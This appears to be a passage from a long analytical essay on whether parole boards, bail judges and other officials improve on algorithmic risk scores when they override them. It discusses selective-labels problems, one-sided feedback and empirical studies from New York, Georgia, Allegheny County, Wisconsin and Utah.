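In the model in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024), delegating to a better-informed agent is the best choice only if the person delegating would make the same decision after seeing the agent's information. Without that agreement, adding a human can make decisions worse than the algorithm's alone. Skill isn't enough to justify a parole board's power to override, because a skilled board can use its information to apply a risk threshold that the legislature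 rejects.

### Omitted-payoff bias

Attributing Board B's score to poor judgment of risk assumes that the board was trying to predict failure. Suppose the board knew that repugnance was unrelated to risk, and denied those people parole because it thought they deserved more punishment. The numbers would be the same. Judging a decision-maker only by the outcome an algorithm predicts, when she also has other aims, leads to what Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted-payoff bias. The payoff is whatever she values, and the comparison omits part of it.

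For bail, the assumption of a single aim roughly holds. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider facts about a defendant only so far as they bear on the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A judge may not detain someone for refusing to admit guilt, for example. If she does so anyway and her failure rate rises, the test can still show that she did worse at the job the law gave her, but it can't show whether the cause was bad prediction or a forbidden motive.

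Even people who share an aim can disagree about how much each kind of failure matters. A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed court dates might look unskilled on a measure that counts them equally. The same could happen in Colorado, where a technical violation of parole counts as a failure. A parole board that worried only about violent crime might do badly by the state's standard even if it chose well by its own.

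A one-directional pattern is even harder to interpret in parole because state laws also tell boards to weigh past crimes. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the criteria for parole resemble those for sentencing, where remorse and just deserts count alongside the risk of reoffending. So Board B may have been following its statute. If so, its score of +10 points measures the additional failures that came from pursuing those other aims, but doesn't show whether the aims justified them.

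A Δ of zero is ambiguous too. A board might gain accuracy from what it learns at hearings and lose the same amount by keeping some low-risk people in prison as punishment. Its Δ would be zero even though it ranks people differently from the algorithm and considers more than risk.

One remedy is to check more outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan point to earlier work on bail in which researchers built an algorithm to predict missed court dates, then showed that it also beat judges on re-arrest, violence and racial disparities. That makes it harder to argue that the judges had given up accuracy on one measure to do better on another. This check doesn't work for punishment, because no later event shows whether someone served the time he deserved.

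Laqueur and Copus accept that omitted-payoff bias affects their comparison of New York's board with a risk ranking. They defend the comparison partly because even people who care about retribution usually agree that risk matters too. They also argue that if the law allows or encourages a board to pursue aims other than reducing risk, the law shares responsibility with the board for the harm they measure. That seems right. Better training in risk prediction might help a board that misjudges danger, but it would not change denials based on other grounds that the legislature told the board to consider.

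## Judging denials when their outcomes are never seen

Comparing a board with an algorithm at the same release rate requires knowing how many of the people the board denied would have failed on parole, and no prison or court records that number.

### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model tries to predict, such as an arrest after release. Labels are selective when they exist only for people a decision-maker chose to release. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict.

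A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. A parole board hears 200 older and 200 younger applicants, and the official data record only their ages. At the hearings, half of each group talk calmly about their plans, while the other half alarm the board, for example by threatening a witness. The board releases all the calm applicants and denies the rest.

| | People | Would fail if released | Board's decision | Outcome in the data |
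|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, calm | 100 | 5 | Release | Yes |
| Older, alarming | 100 | 45 | Deny | No |
| Younger, calm | 100 | 20 | Release | Yes |
| Younger, alarming | 100 | 60 | Deny | No |

The board released 200 people and 25 of them failed, a rate of 12.5%. An analyst trains an algorithm on those 200, among whom 5% of older people and 20% of younger people failed. The algorithm would therefore fill all 200 places with older applicants. The analyst expects 10 of them to fail and reports that the algorithm would cut the failure rate from 12.5% to 5%. In fact, 50 of them would fail, a rate of 25%, which is twice the board's.

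Angelova and colleagues write the mistake as a sum:

apparent gap = true gap + selection bias

Each gap is the human's failure rate minus the algorithm's. The selection bias is the failure rate of everyone the algorithm would release minus the failure rate of those in that group who were actually released. In the example, the apparent gap is +7.5 points, the true gap is −12.5 points, and the selection bias is 20 points.

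The bias makes the algorithm look better than it is when a board denies people because of signs of risk that are missing from the data. Laqueur and Copus point out that the bias reverses if the hidden facts behind the denials are associated with lower risk, because the people denied are then safer than a model predicts. If the hidden facts are unrelated to risk, as a gruesome detail of the crime might be, there is no bias. The size of the correction therefore depends on whether the board denies people because of the danger they pose or for some other reason, which is the question in dispute.

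More data from the same board won't help, because a million further cases would still show older people failing 5% of the time. Retraining can even make the model worse. In an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the error on accepted cases keeps shrinking as the model moves towards the end of its permitted range, so one round of retraining can leave the model as far from the right one as that range allows.

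### One-sided feedback

Missing outcomes also mislead the board itself. When a man it released reoffends, the board learns of it from a police report or a newspaper story. It gets no such feedback on an unneeded denial, because while both men are in prison it can't tell one who would have gone home and kept a job from one who would have robbed someone.

A parole board sees outcomes only for the people it releases, so it can discover that it has underestimated a group's risk, but not that it has overestimated the risk of a group it always denies. Suppose a board releases anyone whose risk it puts below 30%. It thinks burglars fail on parole 15% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. It releases them, sees more failures than it expected and becomes stricter. It also thinks arsonists fail 40% of the time, when the true rate is 15%. It denies them all, so twenty years later it has no more evidence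 about arsonists than it started with, even though it learned correctly from every outcome it saw. One-directional overrides can therefore also arise without fear of blame or a wish to punish.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) that people who select candidates see only how the accepted ones turn out. If most accepted candidates would do well anyway, the selectors come to trust their own judgment even when it adds nothing. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found in *Constructivist Coding* (2007) that people tend to fill in the outcomes they never see with the ones they expected. A board member who did this would remember each person denied parole as someone who would have committed another crime if released.

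The closest experiment to parole is probably *Why So Cynical?* (2010), by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. They greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were honest. Participants who learned how every stranger had behaved became more trusting, while those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted stayed too cynical. The participants risked only a little money, whereas parole board members risk releasing someone who then hurts a person. These higher stakes should make members less willing to release people they doubt, which would leave them with even less to learn from.

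There is some evidence from real courts that a visible failure can distort later decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges' decisions just after they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Judges who did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate became much more likely to detain other, low-scoring defendants, but the failure rate among the people they released did not detectably change. One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence of the next defendant's risk, and no equally vivid event pushes a judge towards release.

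### Apple tasting

Learning theorists model this problem as "apple tasting." *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner who receives apples one at a time and must eat or discard each one. Eating a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. The paper gives recidivism as an example, where release corresponds to eating the apple.

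Suppose only one of many kinds of apple is good, and a learner doesn't know which. If someone told her whether each apple was good, she could discard them all until she heard that one was good, and she would never make a second mistake. Without that information, she could keep discarding the good kind forever. To find it, she has to eat some apples she expects to be rotten.

A bound from 2000 by Helmbold and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues restate, shows what this costs. Let *T* be the number of apples, and take a learner with full feedback who would wrongly eat at most *a* apples and wrongly discard at most *b*. An apple taster can hold her expected mistakes to

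*a* + 2√(*T* × *b*)

In the example, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Over 10,000 apples the guarantee is 200 mistakes, compared with one mistake under full feedback. Raman and colleagues proved that for problems of this sort, no method can keep mistakes from growing with the square root of *T*. If the example is reversed, so that every kind is good except one, the learner can eat everything until she meets the rotten kind, and she makes one mistake in total. The missing feedback adds many mistakes only when the learner has reason to discard nearly everything.

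Letting the learner choose which apple to try next doesn't eliminate mistakes either. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, studied this setting and found that problems fall into four classes. Depending on the class, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples, grows roughly with the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it. The problem in which only one kind of apple is good still belongs to the square-root class.

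These results describe the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the apples or their labels, whereas parole applicants are not selected to mislead the board. The model also assumes better feedback than a board may get. An apple taster notices every good apple she eats, but a board may hear nothing about the people it released who stayed out of trouble. Releasing people in order to learn from the outcomes is also a serious decision, not just a statistical one, because a mistake may lead to an assault.

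### Contraction

The first remedy Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, which they called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues used it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) to compare an algorithm with New York City's bail judges.

For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 70. An analyst can compare the algorithm with the strict judge using only the recorded outcomes of released defendants, without guessing how detained people would have behaved. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores, as if the algorithm had detained them. That leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. If 9 of these 70 failed, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better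 than the strict judge at choosing the 20 additional people to detain.

Contraction assumes that the two judges see similar people, which is plausible only where a court assigns cases more or less at random. The analyst also has to know who decided each case. The method never tests the algorithm on its own, because the ten people the lenient judge detained stay detained. If she used private information to choose them, the algorithm's results benefit from that information.

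That last problem is minor for bail decisions but serious for parole. Laqueur and Copus note that if the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40% of applicants, contraction provides no information about the other 60%. They could not have used the method anyway because their data did not identify the commissioners.

### Extrapolating to a 100% release rate

Angelova and colleagues go further and use a four-step method to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given risk score.

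1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and keep only the defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants whom she released and the failure rate among them.
3. Plot the judges' failure rates against their release rates, fit a line, and read off the failure rate at 100%.
4. Repeat with other cutoffs until there is one to match each judge's overall release rate.

Suppose that, among defendants with risk scores below some cutoff, judges who release 70% see 12% of those released fail, judges who release 80% see 14% fail, and judges who release 90% see 16% fail. Extending this trend to full release gives an estimated failure rate of 18% if the algorithm released the whole group. Averaging over only the defendants whom judges released would give an estimate nearer 14%.

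The first assumption is again that judges see comparable defendants. About 60 judges rotated through shifts in this court, and the defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges who worked similar shifts. The second assumption is that the line continues the same way beyond the data. Unlike many similar studies, the method doesn't assume that judges agree about who is riskier than whom, which would amount to assuming that all judges are equally skilled.

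The second assumption matters more the further the line must be extended beyond the observed release rates. The bail judges released 83% of all defendants, and 88% of those whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so the line has to be extended only a short way. A parole board that releases 20% of applicants might have members whose rates cluster between 15% and 25%. The analyst would then have to extend the line across the remaining 75 percentage points without data, and a curve that looks straight over ten points may bend sharply over that distance.

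### Best and worst cases

An analyst who distrusts all such assumptions can calculate the answer twice, first as if every detained person would have succeeded and then as if every one would have failed. The true answer lies between the two results. When Angelova and colleagues did this with their bail data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. The share is highest if every detained person would have succeeded, because the algorithm would then have been right to release the people that judges detained.

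Parole bounds would usually be wider still. If judges release 88 of 100 defendants and 12 fail, the failure rate if all 100 were released would be between 12% and 24%. If a parole board releases 20 of 100 applicants and 6 fail, that rate would be between 6% and 86%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed their range by extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and using bounds for the remaining cases. The results were close to those from the full extrapolation.

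Two recent papers try to draw stronger conclusions from weak assumptions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that some conclusions need no assumption about whom the decision-maker selected. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong classifications and fairness by whether two groups receive a decision equally often. For some existing algorithms, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tightens bounds on the effect of giving decision-makers an algorithm's advice. In a test using real bail records and simulated outcomes, its bounds were narrower than an earlier method's and always contained the true value. This supports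 the mathematics, but the simulation can't show that real judges meet the method's assumptions.

To get a single number, Liu and colleagues need to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, those released and those denied are equally risky. This assumption is convenient, but it implies that the board has no useful private information, which rules out the error-correction account from the start.

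Another approach uses experts' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) develops it for cases where decision-makers consistently make the same decision. This might be sensible when doctors all send the same kind of patient to hospital, but if a parole board always denies a certain kind of murderer, the method would treat the board's habit as evidence that those prisoners are dangerous. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes more generally that every method of filling in detained people's outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

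A randomized trial solves part of the problem. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with a pretrial risk score, and the score alone. Random assignment makes the first two groups comparable. But it doesn't show how the people detained would have behaved if released, so evaluating the score alone still requires further assumptions.

### What happened to the men New York denied

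Laqueur and Copus trained their New York risk model on 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015. The model used 91 facts about each man, such as his age, sentence and past arrests, to predict whether he would be arrested within three years, either for any offense or for a violent felony. It ranked the men fairly well. When a man who was later arrested was compared with one who wasn't, the arrested man had the higher score 79% of the time, or 72% for violent felony arrests. When they applied the model to men the board had denied, the predicted risks looked much like those of the men it had released. Either the board was paying little attention to risk, or it was seeing dangers that the 91 facts missed. Laqueur and Copus ran three checks to distinguish between these explanations.

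The first test used 3,642 men who had a second hearing before the end of 2015. Laqueur and Copus trained another model to predict the board's decisions from the same records. If hidden facts had led the board to deny these men the first time, it should have released fewer of them at the second hearing than the model predicted. The model predicted that the board would release 20%, and it released 24%. This is indirect evidence at best, because the hearings were usually two years apart and the men may have changed. The test also can't show whether any hidden fact was related to risk.

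The second check is the most useful because it looks at what denied men did after release. Of the men denied between 2012 and 2015, 6,784 got out when their sentences expired and had been free for at least three years. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately, for both low-risk and high-risk men. It slightly underestimated violent arrests, predicting a rate of 9% when the actual rate was 11.7%, a difference of 27 men per 1,000. So the board may well have known something about violence that was missing from the data.

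The men may have grown safer in prison between the denial and the release, which would make the check understate how dangerous they were at the hearing. Laqueur and Copus reply that the typical wait was only about nine months and the average man was 38, well past the age when offending falls fastest. If the men's true risk at the hearing had been double the prediction, their chance of a violent arrest would have had to fall from 18% to 11.7% in nine months. Laqueur and Copus also found no sign that men who waited longer had fewer arrests after release.

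The second check leaves out men with life sentences whom the board kept denying, because those sentences have no maximum and never expire. More than a quarter of the men the board paroled had such sentences. The omitted cases include many of the murder cases in which overrides are most controversial.

The third check uses a change in the board's membership. After critical press coverage in 2016, the governor appointed six new commissioners and did not reappoint three sitting ones. The release rate rose from an average of 20% in 2012–2015 to 31% in 2017. The applicants' recorded characteristics hardly changed between 2016 and 2017, so the 2017 releases probably included many men whom the earlier board would have refused. Among 1,998 men released that year, the model predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. The predicted and actual rates of violent arrest were both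 3%.

Most of these men would have got parole under the old board too, so the average error of 2.6 points may understate the error for the extra releases. If the whole error came from the extra releases, who were about 35% of the group, their true risk was about 50% higher than predicted. The model's errors therefore differed between the two checks on arrests. It underpredicted violent arrests among men released at the end of their sentences, and other kinds of arrests among men released in 2017.

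Laqueur and Copus then asked how large the hidden risk would have to be to justify the board's decisions. They repeated their calculations for 2015, assuming that every man not paroled was up to twice as risky as the model predicted, well beyond the largest error found in the checks.

| 2015 | Actual | If the predictions are right | If true risk among men not paroled is double |
|---|---|---|---|
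| Highest release rate with no higher arrest rate | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, at the actual release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, at the actual release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even with risk doubled, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, or kept its release rate and roughly halved arrests among the men released. By 2018 the board was releasing 43% of applicants and had less room to improve, but with doubled risk it could still have released almost 1.5 times as many.

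"No higher arrest rate" means that the same share of released men would have been arrested, so a board that releases more men would still see more arrests in total. If the rate is 33%, about 7 men are arrested when the board releases 20 of 100 applicants, and about 16 when it releases 49. Someone who wants to minimize crime over the next three years might therefore still prefer the board's low release rate, but would have a hard time defending its choice of whom to release.

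Doubling everyone's risk is also a limited test, because it keeps the denied men in the same order of risk. In the invented example with older and younger applicants, the denied older people were nine times as risky as the model predicted, and a sensitivity analysis that went no higher than double the predicted risk would have missed this. Errors that large should have shown up among the 6,784 men in New York, but they didn't. For men whose sentences could expire, this makes it hard to believe that the board denied parole mainly because of danger that only its members could see.

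### Releases that no board chose

Sometimes a court ruling forces officials to release a group of people they had judged too dangerous, and the outcomes become visible. The classic case is *Baxstrom v. Herold*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1966. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a short sentence for assault in New York when a prison doctor certified him as insane. After his sentence ended, the state kept him in Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison system. The Court held that the state had violated his right to equal protection because it denied him the jury review available to others facing civil commitment and confined him in a prison hospital without a judge finding him dangerously mentally ill.

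New York then had to move 967 patients in the same position out of its two secure hospitals and into ordinary psychiatric ones. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). Over about four years, roughly a fifth of the patients assaulted someone, in or out of hospital, and fewer than 3% went back to a secure hospital. A similar ruling, *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), led Pennsylvania to move several hundred patients out of Farview State Hospital. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found in *The Criminally Insane* (1979) that about one in seven of those released into the community was known to have injured someone within four years.

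By that measure, the officials had been wrong about most of these people. But a fifth is not a trivial rate of assault, and the patients' circumstances probably kept it down. Many were middle-aged by then and had been locked up for years, and many stayed in ordinary hospitals, where staff could still watch them. The follow-ups also don't test individual predictions, because the state had held these patients as a class, often through routine renewals. The results are better evidence about a policy of assuming danger than about how well a psychiatrist could have identified the violent fifth.

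A more recent case provides evidence about people serving life sentences, who are missing from New York's data. In *Unger v. State* (2012), Maryland's highest court opened the way to new trials for people convicted decades earlier under faulty jury instructions. Most were serving life, in a state where governors had for years refused nearly all parole for lifers. Prosecutors agreed to release many of them instead of holding new trials. The Justice Policy Institute, which campaigns for less imprisonment, reported in 2018 that nearly 200 had been released and about 3% had returned to prison for a new crime or a violation. Those released were mostly in their sixties and had unusual help with re-entry. Prosecutors could also still choose to retry someone, so the releases were not wholly independent of risk. The low return rate is therefore good evidence about the risk of releasing old men serving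 life, but much weaker evidence about the risk of releasing a 30-year-old at his first hearing.

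## Do overrides make decisions more accurate?

Bail is a better test of this question than parole, because fewer outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues applied their same-release-rate test to 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. A release counted as a failure if the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again before the case ended.

### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

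The judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. Of every 1,000 people they released, about 159 failed. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of people, about 135 would have failed.

The overrides hardly changed how many people were released. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, and the judges released 83% of defendants. In this city, judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing (roughly 3,800 harsh overrides) and released 54% of those it recommended detaining (roughly 3,200 lenient overrides). The people released through lenient overrides failed more often than the people detained through harsh ones would have if released.

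Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The same figures appear in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than someone choosing at random. Random choice gives the same failure rate as releasing everyone, which they put at 14.7%, while the people the judges actually released failed 15.9% of the time. On these figures, releasing everyone would have lowered the failure rate, though it would have led to more failures in total because more people would have been out. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% from the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, compared with six for the 90%, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

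Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so the judges don't seem to have been better at preventing the more serious failures. When each failure was weighted by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education level or charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

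Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges either. Angelova and colleagues took the 54 judges with enough cases and split their cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose early record predicted a failure rate one point worse than the algorithm's was on average about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

The algorithm was fairly simple and added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of past convictions. A machine-learning model built from the same facts would have cut failures by another 0.4 points and beaten 95% of the judges.

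### What set the better judges apart

To see what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues put judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a weaker group and the rest in a better one. The weaker group's failure rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, and the better group's was 1.5 points lower.

The better judges did not override less often than the others. They also did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race, political party, legal training or time as a prosecutor. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Because eight traits were tested, one result this strong could have occurred by chance.

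The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models had almost identical failure rates, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges had a lower failure rate than the model trained on their decisions, and the weaker judges had a higher one than theirs. So the difference between the groups probably came from information the algorithm didn't have, which helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

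Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted failure well. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

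When they released people, the better judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points less often and required supervision or drug and alcohol treatment more often. Supervision or treatment may itself prevent failures, so some of these judges' advantage could come from the conditions they set rather than from whom they chose to release.

The clearest example of information misleading judges is the weaker judges' reaction when an unrelated defendant, usually one released by a different judge, was arrested for a violent crime. Over the next four shifts, release rates across all the judges fell by 5.4 percentage points, and most of the extra detentions were harsh overrides of low scores. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift.

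Weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while better judges' rates barely changed. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the results suggest a difference between the groups but don't establish one. The recovery within a few shifts points to an overreaction, because a judge who had learned something real about risk would have no reason to forget it so soon.

### Officers who raise risk levels

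Officers who supervise people after release also override risk scores, usually to decide how closely to watch someone. In the US federal system, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment gives each person a risk level, and officers may depart from it. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that these overrides did not improve prediction. Officers nearly always raised the risk level, often because of a sex offence, and people whose level they changed tended to reoffend at rates closer to those of their original level than those of the new one.

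Canadian research on the Level of Service Inventory (LSI) and its successors also suggests that overrides reduce accuracy. These instruments score criminal history along with problems such as unemployment and drug use. *The Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined overrides in Ontario. Assessors used them mainly to raise risk levels, especially for people convicted of sexual offences, and the revised levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

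An invented example shows how an upward override can weaken a forecast. An instrument rates 1,000 people as low risk, of whom 10% reoffend, and 1,000 as high risk, of whom 50% do. Officers move 200 people from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. If the officers have correctly identified high-risk people, about half of the 200 should reoffend. If only 10% do, the reoffending rate in the high-risk group drops from 50% to 43%, which makes the label "high risk" less informative.

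Moving someone to a higher risk level also changes how officers treat them. If closer supervision prevents crime, people who were dangerous may reoffend less than they would have otherwise, and a sound override will look like a mistake. In a study from Georgia that seems to favour harsh overrides, the same problem instead makes overrides look better than they are.

### Why Georgia's result is about supervision

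*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. (Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.) Each person has a risk score from 1 to 10. The recommended supervision level is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialized for 9 and 10, but officers can choose a stricter or looser level. The study focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cutoff. Officers raised the level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941.

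Assamidanov and Powell estimate that raising the level reduced rearrests, while lowering it had no significant effect. Their estimates rely on what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees. They suggest that officers may notice things the algorithm doesn't capture.

The first result doesn't require officers to notice anything. Suppose that 100 people with the same score each have a 60% chance of rearrest under standard supervision and a 50% chance under high supervision. An officer who tosses a coin to choose half of them for high supervision will reduce the rearrest rate in that half by ten percentage points, because high supervision lowers the risk for whoever is chosen. Showing better prediction would require evidence that the people an officer moved up would have been more likely than others with the same score to be rearrested under standard supervision.

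The raw figures show little sign of that. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of the people whose level officers raised, compared with 62% of those whose level they left unchanged. The extra supervision may explain part of that gap. But the people officers moved up were also slightly older and had fewer past felony arrests, though more arrests for violence, so they may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

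Officers could instead be good at knowing who responds to supervision. *Triage Score* separates people into four types by how they would behave with and without an intervention. Some would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, some would reoffend only without the intervention, and some only with it. A risk score can't distinguish people who would reoffend only without supervision from people who would reoffend either way. If Georgia's officers moved people up when supervision would help them and down when it would make no difference, that would produce both of the study's results. But supervision might also have more effect at one cutoff than at another, and an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist.

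The distinction matters a great deal for parole boards because their harsh overrides mean more prison, rather than more contact with an officer as in Georgia. People in prison can't commit offences in the community, whether or not they would have done so if released. Preventing offences in either way is not evidence that the decision-maker picked the right people.

### Screeners who caught a computer error

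The best evidence that humans can correct an algorithm comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses county records to estimate the risk of later trouble, such as the county removing the child from home. For the highest scores, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

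For a time, the software wrongly read some records as zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Screeners didn't ignore the tool, but they didn't follow it blindly either. They investigated 58% of reports in the top group on the recalculated score before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. A report that belonged in the top group was about as likely to be investigated when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

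The investigations supported these choices. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This check is imperfect because the social workers' decisions are also human judgments, and nobody visited the families whose reports screeners had rejected.

Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They showed a clear correction only at the top of the scale, where dismissing a report needed a supervisor's approval. When the display wrongly put a report in that group, they investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for the group as a whole. So their corrections were mainly towards intervention. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern in Maryland, where judges given miscalculated sentencing guidelines tended to discount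 recommendations that were too high but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

Several features of the job probably helped. Screeners heard the call and could open the county's records to see the history that the software had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started afterwards would do as well. Finally, the tool showed only a number. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but screeners might also have decided that they didn't need to check the original records.

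The screeners did correct errors, but only by moving decisions closer to what the algorithm would have recommended if it had worked properly. This doesn't show that they could improve on a correct score, and the bail judges' record suggests that many people can't.

### Trials that randomize who sees the score

Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool, seem to conflict with the results from the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the tool's recommendation. The version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* published in 2025 analyses interim data from that trial on 1,891 first arrests. The judge could release someone without payment or require cash bail. In the Utah trial used in *Triage Score*, judges made the same kind of choice in 9,855 cases, working from paper files without a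 hearing.

The override rates below are calculated from the published counts and percentages, with cash bail treated as the harsh choice. In the rows without the score, the judge never saw the recommendation, so those figures show how often the judge's decision differed from it.

| | Harsh override rate | Lenient override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, without the score | 14.9% | 56.7% |
| Dane County, with the score | 11.4% | 48.4% |
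| Utah, without the score | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, with the score | 72% | 16% |

Judges using the same tool were lenient in Wisconsin and very harsh in Utah, though each place set its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Utah's pattern is even more lopsided than the Colorado parole board's.

In Dane County, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't make the decisions detectably more accurate. The comparison is fairly clean because the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score.

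The researchers then estimated that following the recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent arrest. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also too harsh when given the facts that go into the tool.

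The Wisconsin judge made more accurate decisions than the algorithm, whereas most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made less accurate ones. But the two studies measured different things, because only Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. When the outcome is rare, a stricter rule makes more mistakes even if it ranks people equally well.

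If 5% of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, a rule that requires cash bail for 360 of them at random would make about 342 unnecessary demands for cash and miss 32 of the violent defendants, a total of 374 errors. A rule that requires it for 250 at random would make about 238 unnecessary demands and miss 37, a total of 275. The second rule looks far more accurate, although neither uses any information about the defendants. The Wisconsin judge may have had insight, but some of the judge's advantage over the tool comes from being less strict. That advantage is a good reason to change the tool's cutoff, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling dangerous people from safe ones.

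Utah's raw figures allow a rough check on ranking. They show the share of people rearrested within two years, in cases where the judge did not see the score.

| | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended against release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 9.8% | 17.4% (lenient overrides) |
| Judge required cash bail | 14.0% (harsh overrides) | 23.1% |

Within each column, the judges released the safer people, so they weren't choosing at random. But the people they released against the tool's advice were rearrested more often than the people they subjected to cash bail against its advice. If they had released some of the second group instead of some of the first, they could have released just as many people with fewer rearrests. When judges saw the score, the gap in rearrest rates between the two groups shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1.

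This check is only suggestive, because cash bail keeps some people in jail for part of the two years, which lowers their chance of rearrest and makes the harsh overrides look less justified than they were. After the researchers adjusted for what judges knew about each case, whether judges did better with the score depended on how much harm one attributed to cash bail. Judges who saw the score were more lenient, so their decisions looked better when that assumed harm was greater.

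Small effects like these are typical. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on AI and judicial decisions and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Pennsylvania's board and its forecasts

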